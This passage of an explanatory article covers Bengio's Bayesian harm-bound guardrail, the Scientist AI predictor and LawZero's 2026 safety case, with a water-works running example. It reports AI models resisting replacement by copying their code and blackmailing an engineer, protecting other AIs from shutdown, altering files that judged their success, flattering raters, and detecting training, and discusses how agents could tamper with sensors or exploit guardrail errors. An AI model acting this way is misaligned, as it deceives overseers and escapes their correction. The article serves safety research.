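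If the prior gives the true hypothesis no weight, the posterior may not even settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only two hypotheses put its chance of heads at 60% and 40%. Bengio and colleagues show that each hypothesis's posterior then keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1, however many times the coin is tossed.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned forum note, argues that this assumption undermines the guarantee, because confirming that the list contains an adequate model of the world would require the same check that the guarantee was supposed to replace. The objection is sound but a little too strong, since it is easier to include the truth among a million hypotheses than to pick it out. The note also claims that nothing remains of the result if the truth is missing, but Bengio and colleagues point out that with independent data the posterior then concentrates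 on the hypotheses closest to the truth.

That is only a limited help, because the closest hypothesis is the one that best fits the data, which may not be the one that best predicts harm. If the real pump is the unlisted 20-litre one, the 12-litre hypothesis will fit the flow measurements best. With 85 litres in the tank, the guardrail will then predict a level of at most 97 after the next minute, but the real pump can make the tank overflow.

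### An exploding slot machine

The researchers tested the rules on a "bandit", a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of several arms and receives a reward. Their bandit has ten arms and explodes if a reward is too high. Each arm has some of ten possible features, which the agent can see, and a hidden list contains the features that increase the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of its features on that list, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every reward.

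An explosion counts as a death and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts for up to 25 pulls. The researchers set the explosion limit at the average reward of the best arm in an average episode, so in a typical episode the best arm explodes about every second time. They wanted to imitate a conflict between profit and safety. If a guardrail rejects all ten arms, the episode also ends. They ran 10,000 episodes and varied the harm threshold:

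| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating": uses the risk under the true list | Almost none at low thresholds, many at 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | None at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with cheating |
| Worst kept hypothesis, α near 0 | Few, because it rejects almost everything | Low |
| Worst kept hypothesis, α near 1 | Frequent, because it rarely rejects anything | Higher, until early deaths cut it short |
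| Hypothesis with the largest product | Similar to α near 0 | Similar to α near 0 |

At intermediate values of α, the cautious rule performed about as well as the average, which is much simpler to calculate. The cautious rule sometimes had more deaths and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. However, the experiment favoured the average, because the researchers drew the hidden lists with exactly the probabilities that the agent assumed. The cautious rule is meant to protect against a prior that gives the truth too little weight, and this experiment did not include such a prior.

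The theorem also covers only very small cut-offs here. Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005, and a cut-off of 0.1 has no guarantee. In a separate run without a guardrail, where the agent pulled arms at random, larger cut-offs still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem requires. But they usually underestimated the risk for arms where it was truly 50%. The good overall rate came from less dangerous arms, where an error matters less.

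### Small risks that add up

The guardrail that knew the true list still allowed many deaths at a threshold of 10%, because the threshold applies to each pull separately. If every pull carries a 10% risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 pulls is

1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 0.93.

Keeping the risk for the whole episode below 1% would require a threshold of about 0.04% per pull. An agent that takes 10,000 actions would need a threshold of about 0.0001% per action, and a worst-case rule will rarely produce a bound that low. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a follow-up on Bengio's later design, adds a limit on the increase in risk over a whole series of outputs.

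Harm can also build up through steps that are individually harmless. The agent in the waterworks might close one valve after another, each for a good reason, until a surge in pressure has no outlet. A check that tests only whether the next step causes a burst may approve all of them. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies control theory to this problem and defines the largest set of states from which an AI agent can still stay safe. As with the water tank's backup controller, the guardrail should reject any step that leaves this set, even if the step itself would not cause a burst. Computing the set for a real agent requires predicting the consequences of its actions many steps ahead.

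Bengio and colleagues could include such cases by defining harm as "a burst at any time in the next year". The oracle would then also have to predict what the agent will do after the action under review.

### Hypotheses that no data refute

Overcaution is the first open problem the researchers list. Some simple hypotheses predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of data. For example, one such hypothesis could be that the main is safe at every pressure it has had so far but will burst at any higher one. Years of normal operation cannot refute this hypothesis, and if its prior is large enough for the guardrail to keep it, the agent can never try a higher pressure.

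One remedy the researchers suggest is a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour. If an experienced engineer raises the pressure and the main holds, this refutes the hypothesis. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) develops the idea for a Bayesian agent that also considers worlds in which its reward suddenly drops to a large negative value. When even the agent's best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes over. A theorem shows that the mentor rarely takes over. The protection against catastrophes depends on the mentors never causing one.

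*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses an argument like the one behind Rice's theorem to conclude that no guardrail algorithm can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. A finite blacklist cannot even block every dangerous program. Bengio and colleagues' rule accepts some risk up to the threshold, a small probability that the bound is wrong, and an unknown number of unnecessary refusals, rather than attempting a perfect separation.

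### Computing the posterior

A computer can update 1,024 hypotheses exactly. With 100 features instead of ten, there would be about 10^30 possible lists, and a realistic theory of the world is far more complicated than a list of features. The researchers therefore propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior directly. Finding the kept hypotheses is harder, since it requires searching for theories that are both plausible and alarming. They suggest that partial explanations might be enough, like the stories people tell themselves before a dangerous decision about what could go wrong.

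In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio sees an advantage in this approach because such estimates can converge to the true posterior with more computing power and no additional data. The growth in computing that makes AI more dangerous could therefore also make the guardrail more accurate. But more computing power would not add a hypothesis that the prior left out. The co-author who posted the paper on the forum agrees with the likely objection that obtaining the oracle is the hard part.

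With an exact posterior, the theorem covers all actions at once. As long as the guardrail keeps the true hypothesis, it rejects every plan whose true risk is above the threshold, so an agent gains nothing by proposing 500 dangerous plans in the hope that one is accepted. An approximate posterior also loses this guarantee, because a trained network makes errors that a capable agent could search for. The researchers leave open how to make sure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit such errors.

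### What counts as a burst

The theorems treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, and each hypothesis must give its probability. The developer doesn't have to write a formal rule for harm, but the oracle needs some source of information about it, which the researchers leave to future work. They consider it impractical to label enough examples by hand, so they want the oracle to translate a rule in ordinary language into several formal interpretations and assign each a probability.

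The company might, for instance, forbid the agent to "disrupt the supply" without making clear whether five minutes of low pressure at 3 a.m. would count. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out Bengio's wider plan, proposes that the guardrail raise a warning if harm is plausible under any reasonable interpretation. This applies the cautious rule to words and has the same drawback, because considering more interpretations can only increase refusals. People can reduce refusals by stating their meaning more precisely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* also leaves the definition of a harmful event to people, because it is a value judgment.

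Harm also has to show up in the data, so an agent can cheat by hiding it. Suppose the company learns of bursts only from a sensor. One hypothesis defines harm as a burst, and another defines it as a sensor report of a burst. Both fit the data equally well while the sensor works. An agent that only had to avoid reports could disable the sensor. Mains could then burst without any reports arriving, and the data would favour the second hypothesis.

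The kept set offers some protection here. If α is small enough, the set will very probably contain both hypotheses for as long as the sensor works. If the hypothesis about real bursts also treats tampering with the sensor as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt to tamper. The guardrail has to stop that first attempt, because it can no longer rely on the data afterwards.

### After a refusal

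People have to choose both numbers in the rule. Setting the harm threshold means deciding how much risk the town should accept in return for better water pressure, and those who live above the main have more at stake than the company. In the example, the bound is 0.1% or 90% depending on the cut-off. To set the cut-off, someone has to judge how much weight the prior gives to the truth, without knowing what the truth is.

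They also have to decide what happens when the guardrail refuses an action. In the bandit experiment the episode ended, but a waterworks has to keep running. *OSGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail for AI agents that operate computers. When this guardrail refuses an action, it sends the agent a short explanation, and the agent proposes a different action. The guardrail is a prompted AI model without a Bayesian bound, so each new proposal is another chance for it to approve a risky action by mistake.

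Sometimes the best response to a refusal is to collect evidence. Suppose the company has set α at 0.005, and an inspector uses a test that detects 95% of cracks and never reports one that isn't there. If the test finds nothing, the posterior of "cracked" falls from 2% to about 0.1%. The guardrail then drops that hypothesis, which lowers the bound from 90% to 5%. That is below the 10% threshold, so the agent may now raise the pressure.

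But an inspection takes time. If a fire breaks out that night and the hydrants need more pressure, someone needs to have decided beforehand who may overrule the guardrail.

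## Scientist AI, a predictor without goals as overseer

Scientist AI is Bengio's plan for building the oracle that the water main's guardrail needs. He and twelve co-authors describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 research plan with no equations or experiments. They fear that companies will build agents more intelligent than people before anyone knows how to control them. Scientist AI could become just as intelligent, but it is meant to have no goals, so people could use it to check what agents propose to do.

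### What makes a system an agent

The researchers trace agency to three properties, which a system can have to different degrees:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, may be very intelligent but has no affordances.
- Goal-directedness means favouring some outcomes over others. A chess program has it because it selects moves that lead to winning rather than losing.
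- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

They claim that an AI needs intelligence, goals and the ability to act to escape human control, so removing any one of these should prevent most disasters of this kind. A system without goals has no reason to deceive anyone, however much it knows, and a system that can't act can't carry out a plan. Limiting intelligence can also help, for example in narrow agents such as self-driving cars. But an overseer has to be intelligent enough to understand what a highly capable agent is doing, so they limit Scientist AI's goals and ability to act instead.

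Under the Scientist AI proposal's definition, a program that estimates how likely a photograph is to show a cat has no goal if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if its developers give cats twice the weight of dogs. A language model that has only learned to predict text has no goals, but it usually acquires them when developers reward it for answers people like. Even without such rewards, if a prompt describes a person with a goal, the model will write what that person would. Scientist AI should also carry no memory from one question to the next, because an agent has to keep track of a goal to pursue it.

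The researchers try to keep the system free of goals and also limit its affordances. They allow it to output only probabilities, and each question should have just one correct answer. They think either restriction would be enough but impose both in case one fails. This gives less protection than it seems to, because both restrictions depend on the same training. That training is supposed to keep the system free of goals, and the system lacks a choice of answers only if it has been trained to give the correct one. If the training goes wrong, both restrictions may fail together.

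### Theories first, then answers

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine uses them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. If brown water comes out of a town's taps, the world model might propose that rust has come loose in an old main, or that firefighters have opened a hydrant and stirred up sediment. Each theory is a chain of causes and effects that people can read, and each has a probability. To estimate how likely the water is to be clear tomorrow, the inference machine averages the theories' predictions, giving more weight to the more probable theories.

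The researchers separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how something works is often much simpler than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page, but playing the game well takes a large neural network. DeepMind's program AlphaGo became better than any person by practising on games generated from those rules. A world model could likewise generate practice questions for the inference machine. However, Scientist AI has to learn its world model, whereas the rules of Go are known exactly. The researchers acknowledge that their methods have so far worked only for specialised theories short enough for a small network to generate.

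Each answer can come with a margin of error for the network's mistakes, and this margin should shrink with more training. But it can't reveal a good theory that the system has never considered. The researchers compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where a climber would have to stand on every spot to be sure of finding every peak. They would give the system all the theories human scientists have proposed, so that it at least doesn't miss those.

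A theory might also fit the data while containing hidden instructions that steer the answers. The prior penalizes the added length, so ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. But this penalty is only guaranteed in the exact posterior, which a trained network approximates, and the researchers want more work on the problem.

Even a perfectly accurate predictor can influence events. Suppose people fill their bathtubs when they hear that a water shortage is likely. If the system reports a 90% chance of a shortage, they fill their bathtubs and the chance is 90%. If it reports 10%, they don't, and the chance is 10%. Both answers are correct, so a system that could choose between them could influence whether the shortage happens. The researchers would instead ask the system how likely a shortage would be if nobody saw its answer. The bathtubs then stay empty,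 and the only correct answer is 10%. A second copy of the system would estimate whether releasing that answer could do harm.

Contradictory questions leave a similar gap. If someone asks what happens when a valve is both open and closed, the condition has probability zero, and the formula for the answer divides zero by zero. Any number would then satisfy the training objective. The researchers want the guardrail to reject such questions, along with some that have very improbable premises, because a capable agent could use them to look for loopholes.

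### Choosing experiments and building smarter AI

Besides overseeing agents, Scientist AI could help researchers decide which experiment to do next. Suppose a town has lead in its water, and it is equally likely to come from the pipes in old houses or from the treatment works. Both theories predict a 90% chance of finding lead in an old house, so a test there would not help distinguish them. In a new house on the same supply, the treatment-works theory still predicts 90%, but the pipe theory predicts 10%. A test there would provide, on average, about 0.53 of the one bit of information needed to settle the question.

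People would carry out the experiment and give the result to the system. The guardrail would also check proposed experiments, because the most informative one may be dangerous. For example, the quickest way to learn how much lead harms people would be to expose them to it.

The researchers also want help in finding out whether and how anyone can build a safe agent that is far more intelligent than people. Their one stated reason for building such an agent is that humanity may need it as a defence against a dangerous one that somebody else has built. An untrusted agent helping with this research could plant back doors in the code it proposed for its successor, but they hope an honest predictor would not.

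### One proposal on its way through the guardrail

Suppose an AI agent runs the town's water supply and proposes to shut off one street for 20 minutes at 3 a.m. to isolate a leaking valve. The company has told the guardrail, "Do not leave customers without water." The check would go like this:

1. The world model lists plausible interpretations of the rule. On a strict reading, every interruption breaks it. On a lenient reading, an interruption breaks it only if somebody urgently needs water at the time. Say the strict reading has a probability of 25% and the lenient one 75%.
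2. The inference machine estimates the risk of breaking the rule on each reading. It is 100% on the strict reading and perhaps 4% on the lenient one.
3. The guardrail compares the risk with a threshold and approves or blocks the action.

The result depends on how the guardrail combines the two readings. The average risk is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.28.

With a threshold of 30%, the agent is allowed to shut off the street's water. But in their list of steps, the researchers use the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation. Here that probability is 100%, so the guardrail would block the action. If the company adds that short interruptions at night are acceptable unless somebody urgently needs water, only the lenient interpretation remains and both methods give 4%.

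In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Bengio calls the threshold a "normative choice" that society should make for each kind of harm. People therefore have several decisions to make:

| Decision | Bengio's plan | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as harm | People describe it in ordinary language, and the AI estimates what they meant | "Do not leave customers without water" |
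| How much risk is acceptable | Society decides, depending on the harm | 30% for a short interruption, far less for contaminated water |
| What follows a refusal | A simpler, more restricted AI takes over, or the guardrail refers the case to people | The night engineer gets a call |
| Who may overrule a refusal | Left open | Perhaps the engineer, if the leak is flooding a cellar |

Bengio also concedes in the interview that a guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing", because it decides what to let through. The predictor still has no goal. The goal of avoiding harm is in the program around it, where people can read and change it.

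### Where oversight becomes delegation

With the guardrail, people decide on the rules for actions instead of on each action. Whether this strengthens human oversight depends on what it replaces. If an engineer who knows the streets now approves every closure, she loses influence over each case. But nobody could examine every step of an agent that acts thousands of times an hour, and the usual alternative is to have another AI watch it.

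Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, mentions that Anthropic appeared to be using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos itself. A company that doesn't trust a model to act has little reason to trust the same model to report on its actions. A predictor that learned in a different way is less likely to share the agent's hidden goals, even if it is less intelligent.

People could also ask the predictor why it rates a closure as risky, and then ask for the evidence behind each reason. The researchers expect limits here as well, because the most accurate answer will often be hard to explain fully. A physicist, for instance, can judge at a glance how water will flow without being able to describe how her brain does it.

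Bengio's main condition is that the overseer be at least as capable as the agent, which might otherwise find a way around it. He and his co-authors set this condition in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, and TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him saying that the overseer must be at least as intelligent as the agent. The condition makes people more dependent on the overseer. If they can't follow what the agent is doing, they probably can't judge the overseer's verdict on it either, and a probability, unlike a proof, comes with no certificate that a small program could check.

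People can still compare the overseer's estimates with what happens. But they can learn little from a record of harmless approvals about how well it would judge an unusual action, which is when they need it most. The actions it blocks have no outcome to compare with its estimates, so unnecessary refusals are hard to count. The researchers suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could check the first when the stakes are high, but two copies with the same training would tend to make the same mistakes.

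### Oracles and tools

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a similar idea in *Thinking Inside the Box*, an "oracle AI" that acts in the world only by answering questions. They considered ways of controlling it, such as isolating it physically, limiting what people may ask it and shaping its motives. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, partly because it could influence the people who read its answers.

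Bengio thinks earlier researchers worried about oracles because they assumed developers would train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results. An oracle that earns rewards for accurate predictions far into the future has a reason to lie now if the lie gets it more computing power later. It also has a reason to make the world easier to predict, and a world without people would be more predictable. Scientist AI would instead learn from how well it explains past data, with no reward for the effects of its answers. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, calls this condition consequence invariance and bases its 2026 safety case on it.

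Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed building "tool AI" instead of agents. His example was Google Maps, which calculates and displays a route but leaves the driver to decide whether to take it. The independent writer Gwern Branwen objected in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that people would turn such tools into agents. One reason is economic. A company whose AI trades immediately will usually beat a rival that waits for a person to approve every trade. Gwern also argued that agents can become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to collect and what to compute next.

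In the interview, Wiblin raises the second argument, that a predictor can't learn enough. Bengio replies that a good predictor can calculate which experiment would be most informative, and that it can learn practical skills from records of what other agents did and what happened. This is a reasonable answer, but somebody still has to do the experiments and produce the records. If people do all of that, the system will learn more slowly than an agent that does it by itself.

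Bengio largely accepts the economic argument. He says the world wants agents, and after the guardrail he plans to build one from the predictor. He had already presented non-agentic AI as a start towards safe agents in an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, but he now admits that his presentations overemphasized the predictor alone.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

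A program only has to ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, and include the result in the next question to turn the predictor into an agent. In 2025, Bengio and his co-authors warned that a user could do this deliberately or by accident. They proposed that another copy of Scientist AI judge the risk of each question and answer, and that the answer be withheld if the risk was too high.

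Bengio now proposes to do this deliberately, by asking for the probability that an action achieves both the user's goal and a safety goal. The agent could still search for the guardrail's mistakes, and Bengio calls a fully adversarial contest between the two "hopeless". He would therefore use one neural network for both and train the agent to avoid actions for which the guardrail's estimate is uncertain.

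This solution isn't available for the guardrail's first planned use, watching over agents that other companies have already trained, because LawZero does not control how those agents learn. If one of them has learned what earlier guardrails rejected, it could look for what the new one misses. Bengio is therefore more modest about this use. He hopes the guardrail would reduce the risk and give developers more time to build the safer agent.

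### Competition, cost and misuse

Bengio thinks most companies take risks because they would otherwise fall behind their competitors and because they don't know how to make a system that is both competitive and safe. If Scientist AI were both, using it would be in their interest, and governments could more easily require it. He admits that some companies would still cut corners, so he wants regulation too.

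The argument depends on the method's cost. Bengio expects training to cost about the same as for current models, because Scientist AI would use the same kinds of networks and the same raw data in a different format. A separate overseer as large as the agent would roughly double the cost of computing, but he thinks a guardrail might need less computing power because it specialises in predicting harm. Such a guardrail would meet his condition on capability only if recognising a harmful plan takes less computation than devising it. That is plausible for an obvious break-in but less so for a plan with several hidden steps.

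Bengio expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, since it would have to reason in clearer steps and look for causes. Wiblin doubts this, because companies would presumably already be investing in it if that were true. Bengio answers that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies focus entirely on small improvements to their current approach. Both points may be true, but neither is evidence that the new approach works better. The first users might be banks or other organisations that can't accept an unreliable agent and would settle for a less capable one.

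Others may prefer to spend their limited time on fixing current systems. Wiblin illustrates their reasoning with invented numbers. If simple fixes reduce the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, even a perfect method could then reduce it by only another 10 percentage points. Bengio does not dispute the arithmetic but wants people to try both approaches, because the fixes may stop working as AI becomes more capable and he considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

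Misuse is harder to prevent with a better predictor. An honest system could still help someone design a biological weapon or write propaganda tailored to each voter. The guardrail could refuse such requests, but whoever controls the system can remove it or raise its threshold for refusing. Bengio says his guarantee covers what an AI does of its own accord, not what bad people do with it. He now thinks a small group seizing power with AI is probably more likely than an unintended loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control.

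Bengio would like a coalition of countries to develop AI together and agree not to use it to dominate others, so that no single government or company controls it. Wiblin objects that 20 governments could also oppress the rest of the world, or their own people. In reply, Bengio proposes a treaty with clear commitments, preferably starting among democracies, but he doesn't claim it is certain to work. Governance matters for the guardrail too, because society can set the threshold only if some institution lets it.

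### LawZero and the agents of 2026

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers. According to TRT World, its backers include the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. By the time of the 2026 interview, it had raised about $35 million from donors, and Bengio expected government funding to bring the total to hundreds of millions. That amount may pay for a demonstration, but he thinks a full-scale agent would cost billions.

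In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio says he founded LawZero partly because AI models had resisted replacement in experiments. One model copied its code to where the new version would run, and another blackmailed an engineer. He compares current training to teaching an actor to imitate and please people, including sociopaths. He says Scientist AI should be more like a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without behaving like one.

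Bengio had stronger examples in 2026, when agents did harm outside the laboratory. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, Bengio traces such behaviour to two stages of training. Models first learn to imitate human writing, and so pick up some of the writers' goals. Trial-and-error training then rewards them for reasoning correctly, completing tasks and pleasing human raters.

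Each stage can produce goals that nobody chose. Raters often prefer flattery to the truth, so models learn to flatter. An agent can achieve more of almost any goal if it stays in operation, so reward-seeking favours self-preservation. Imitating human text may reinforce this. Agents with overlapping goals all benefit from cooperating. Bengio says in the interview that some models have protected other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain by rewards, since it doesn't obviously help the model, but easy to explain by imitation.

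TuttoTech's *Yoshua Bengio mette in guardia dagli agenti IA* (2026), an Italian summary of the post, gives Bengio's account of the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents had found out how to change files or programs that determined whether they had succeeded. He connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. Because more capable agents search better, he expects such behaviour to become more serious unless developers change how they train models.

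Bengio presents these explanations as hypotheses. They fit the incidents well, and if they are right, better containment alone would not remove the cause. They are evidence against the current way of training agents, but they do not yet show that his alternative works. The incidents also do not show that a Scientist AI was needed to stop these agents. A much simpler monitor might recognise and block an attempt to alter the scoring program, provided it saw every action and could intervene in time.

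### What LawZero has tested

LawZero has published more theory than results. In July 2026, it announced a mathematical safety case for the predictor in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*. An experiment on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off part of that activity or by adding random noise. They then asked the model which sentence it had been processing when the disturbance occurred. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy, and learned to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance when given examples in the prompt.

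Developers sometimes switch off numbers in this way during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model might use this to recognise that it is being trained. It could then behave well only during training. This supports Bengio's worry about current models but does not test Scientist AI.

In the interview, Bengio describes two experiments that should show whether LawZero's training method makes models more honest and whether they lose any capability. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the second, it would take a larger existing model and continue training it with the new method. The second approach is much cheaper and closer to something companies could use, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply.

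LawZero found that most of the open models it tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after even a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had tuned them too closely to those tests. A lower score would therefore not show that the new method makes a model less capable, so LawZero needs another way to compare capability.

Bengio planned to release the software for preparing the training data first, along with a guardrail that was either small or based on an existing model. He said this could happen quickly with enough staff, and he expected the engineering for a stronger demonstration to happen in "the coming year or two" (2027 or 2028). The agent might take years longer. If a small model proved more honest than its ordinary counterpart, that would be a good reason to fund a larger one. But a guardrail also has to withstand an agent that looks for its mistakes,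 and comparing the two models' honesty doesn't test that.

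## LawZero's 2026 safety case for Scientist AI

The guardrail for the water main assumed an exact posterior. Scientist AI would be a trained network that only approximates one, and training might give it goals that nobody intended. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and 15 co-authors argue that such goals are very unlikely if developers prepare the data and train the network in a particular way. They prove an upper bound on the probability, but nobody knows yet how large the bound is.

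### Keeping claims apart from facts

Models that imitate human text pick up the writers' false claims as well as their goals, so LawZero wants to change the data first. Its process, called contextualization, turns every item of raw data into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place.

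Suppose a water company's spokesman tells the local paper that the water is safe. The record would be "On 3 May, the company's spokesman told the local paper that the water was safe", which is true even if the water is poisonous. Whether the water is safe becomes a latent variable, an unobserved fact whose probability the system must estimate.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that safe and unsafe water are equally likely at first, and that the spokesman would call the water safe in 95% of cases when it is safe and in 80% when it isn't. His statement raises the probability that the water is safe to only 54%. If an independent laboratory that would call the water safe in 95% of cases when it is safe and in 5% when it isn't then says the same, the probability rises further, to 96%. A system that imitated text would learn the same sentence from the spokesman and the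 laboratory.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet full of claims that the Earth is flat. Each copy would make an ordinary model more likely to repeat the claim, but a model with contextualized data would mostly learn more about the people who make the claim. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* extends the idea to attacks. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the system only learns that somebody wrote them.

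Bengio and his co-authors specify what contextualization must achieve but don't supply an algorithm for it. A small change in wording can make a true statement false. If a pressure gauge has stuck at 3.1 bar, for example, "the gauge read 3.1 bar" is true but "the pressure was 3.1 bar" is false. One of LawZero's own examples of a factual statement is the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, which assumes that the thermometers worked. The designers also have to decide which scientific statements are well enough established to count as facts.

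### The Predictor and the Explainer

The Predictor does the job that the inference machine had in the 2025 plan. It can answer immediately or with the help of the Explainer, a second network that proposes unobserved facts relevant to the question.

For example, an engineer asks how likely Mill Street is to have low water pressure tomorrow. The Explainer proposes the statement "a valve near Mill Street is stuck". The Predictor puts the probability of this at 30%, and the probability of low pressure at 80% if the valve is stuck and 10% if it isn't. The average is

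0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

If the Predictor's immediate answer was 5%, the two answers conflict, and training penalises such conflicts. The researchers expect this to make it hard for the system to give a plausible explanation that doesn't support its answer.

When someone has made a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. Without this rule, the Predictor might get little practice at judging facts in fields with few direct measurements. Even with the rule, "the water is safe" could come to mean "trustworthy people would say that the water is safe". The researchers reply that real facts make better explanations. One contaminated reservoir can explain the laboratory results, the full waiting rooms and the spokesman's evasive answers, which would otherwise need separate explanations.

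This is persuasive when the sources have separate access to the facts. If they copy from each other or share a prejudice, the prejudice may be the simpler explanation for what they say. The researchers accept that their argument is an assumption that needs testing.

Fornasiere and colleagues say the part that generates explanations does not need to be highly trusted, because the Predictor, which estimates probabilities, checks its output. But the Predictor is itself a large network, unlike the short checker in proof-carrying code, so the safety case has to establish that the Predictor is trustworthy.

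### No rewards for what answers cause

Consequence invariance forbids the training process from rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor because of what its answers cause or would cause. The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but only from a fixed set of data.

The reason is easiest to see in the town where people fill their bathtubs when they expect a water shortage, so that forecasts of 10% and 90% both come true. Suppose a forecast of 50% does too. Developers might score forecasts by their squared error, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0. On average, the 50% forecast scores 0.25, and the 90% forecast scores

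0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09.

A lower score is better, so rewarding accuracy after release would favour the forecast that causes a shortage over the one that leaves the outcome uncertain. The 10% forecast would score as well as the one that causes a shortage, but no better, so training would not favour it.

The requirement also rules out less obvious choices, such as releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often. Developers may still record what happened and use it as ordinary data for a later training run. A company that keeps retraining until its customers like the result is arguably also selecting for consequences, and inspecting the training code alone would not reveal this.

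The researchers also define consequence-invariance mathematically. They consider every way of swapping possible futures that leaves the past and the prior's probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats each predictor the same as the version of that predictor with the futures swapped.

In one of their examples, a marker moves one place left or right along a line at each step. A predictor forecasts the probability of a move to the right, and any forecast from 25% to 75% becomes the real probability. To steer the marker towards +5 from everywhere, the predictor could forecast 75% at every position below +5, including −3 and +3, and 25% at every position above it. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at +3 has to forecast 25% at −3, and can't steer towards +5 from both positions.

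It could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The researchers acknowledge this gap and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries people can describe in the system's language, which they have not analysed. This could be a serious limitation outside simple examples. For example, a burst main is much less likely than an intact one, so no symmetry that preserves probabilities can simply swap the two.

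The definition applies to training because the Predictor will make uneven mistakes as it approaches the posterior. The researchers concede that the property is difficult to test from the system's behaviour, but they think developers can choose a training objective that has it by design.

### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

Someone still has to choose a forecast when several would be accurate if released. The 2025 plan avoided this choice by having the system estimate how likely the event would be if nobody saw the forecast, but that estimate may be wrong once people see it. In the 2026 design, the system estimates how likely a shortage would be if it released a forecast q, and looks for a q that equals that estimate. In the bathtub example, 10%, 50% and 90% all qualify.

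The scaffold, which is ordinary code around the Predictor, chooses among them and must follow explicit criteria that people have audited. For instance, it could choose 10% because a shortage would do harm.

Sometimes no forecast qualifies. Suppose that people save water if they hear that the chance of a shortage is 50% or more, which reduces the chance to 20%, and that any lower forecast leaves it at 80%. Reporting 80% then makes the chance 20%, and reporting 20% makes it 80%. The scaffold can then release the forecast with the smallest error, which is 50%, though this is still 30 percentage points too high.

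This is the most convincing of the researchers' replies to objections, because it moves a choice that could have been hidden in a network into code that people can read. But whoever writes the criteria influences the town. Few would object to choosing a forecast that prevents a water shortage, but choosing between election forecasts would be much more contentious. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing without regard to consequences, for example by taking the least committal forecast about the future. In the bathtub example that would be 50%, so LawZero's two documents can lead to different forecasts.

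The method also needs accurate answers about forecasts that the system never releases, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. The later paper proposes creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. It is not yet known whether what the system learns from toy situations will apply to a whole town.

### When the guardrail withholds an answer

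Before releasing an answer, the guardrail asks the Predictor for two probabilities of harm, one if the system answers and one if it abstains. It compares them by their log-odds. For a probability p, these are

ln(p / (1 − p)).

If the probability of harm is 0.02 with an answer and 0.001 without one, the log-odds are about −3.9 and −6.9, a difference of about 3.0. A guardrail with a threshold of 2 therefore withholds the answer, and the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so the user gets no answer.

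A threshold of 2 lets the odds of harm grow by a factor of up to about 7.4, whatever they were before. This has an odd effect:

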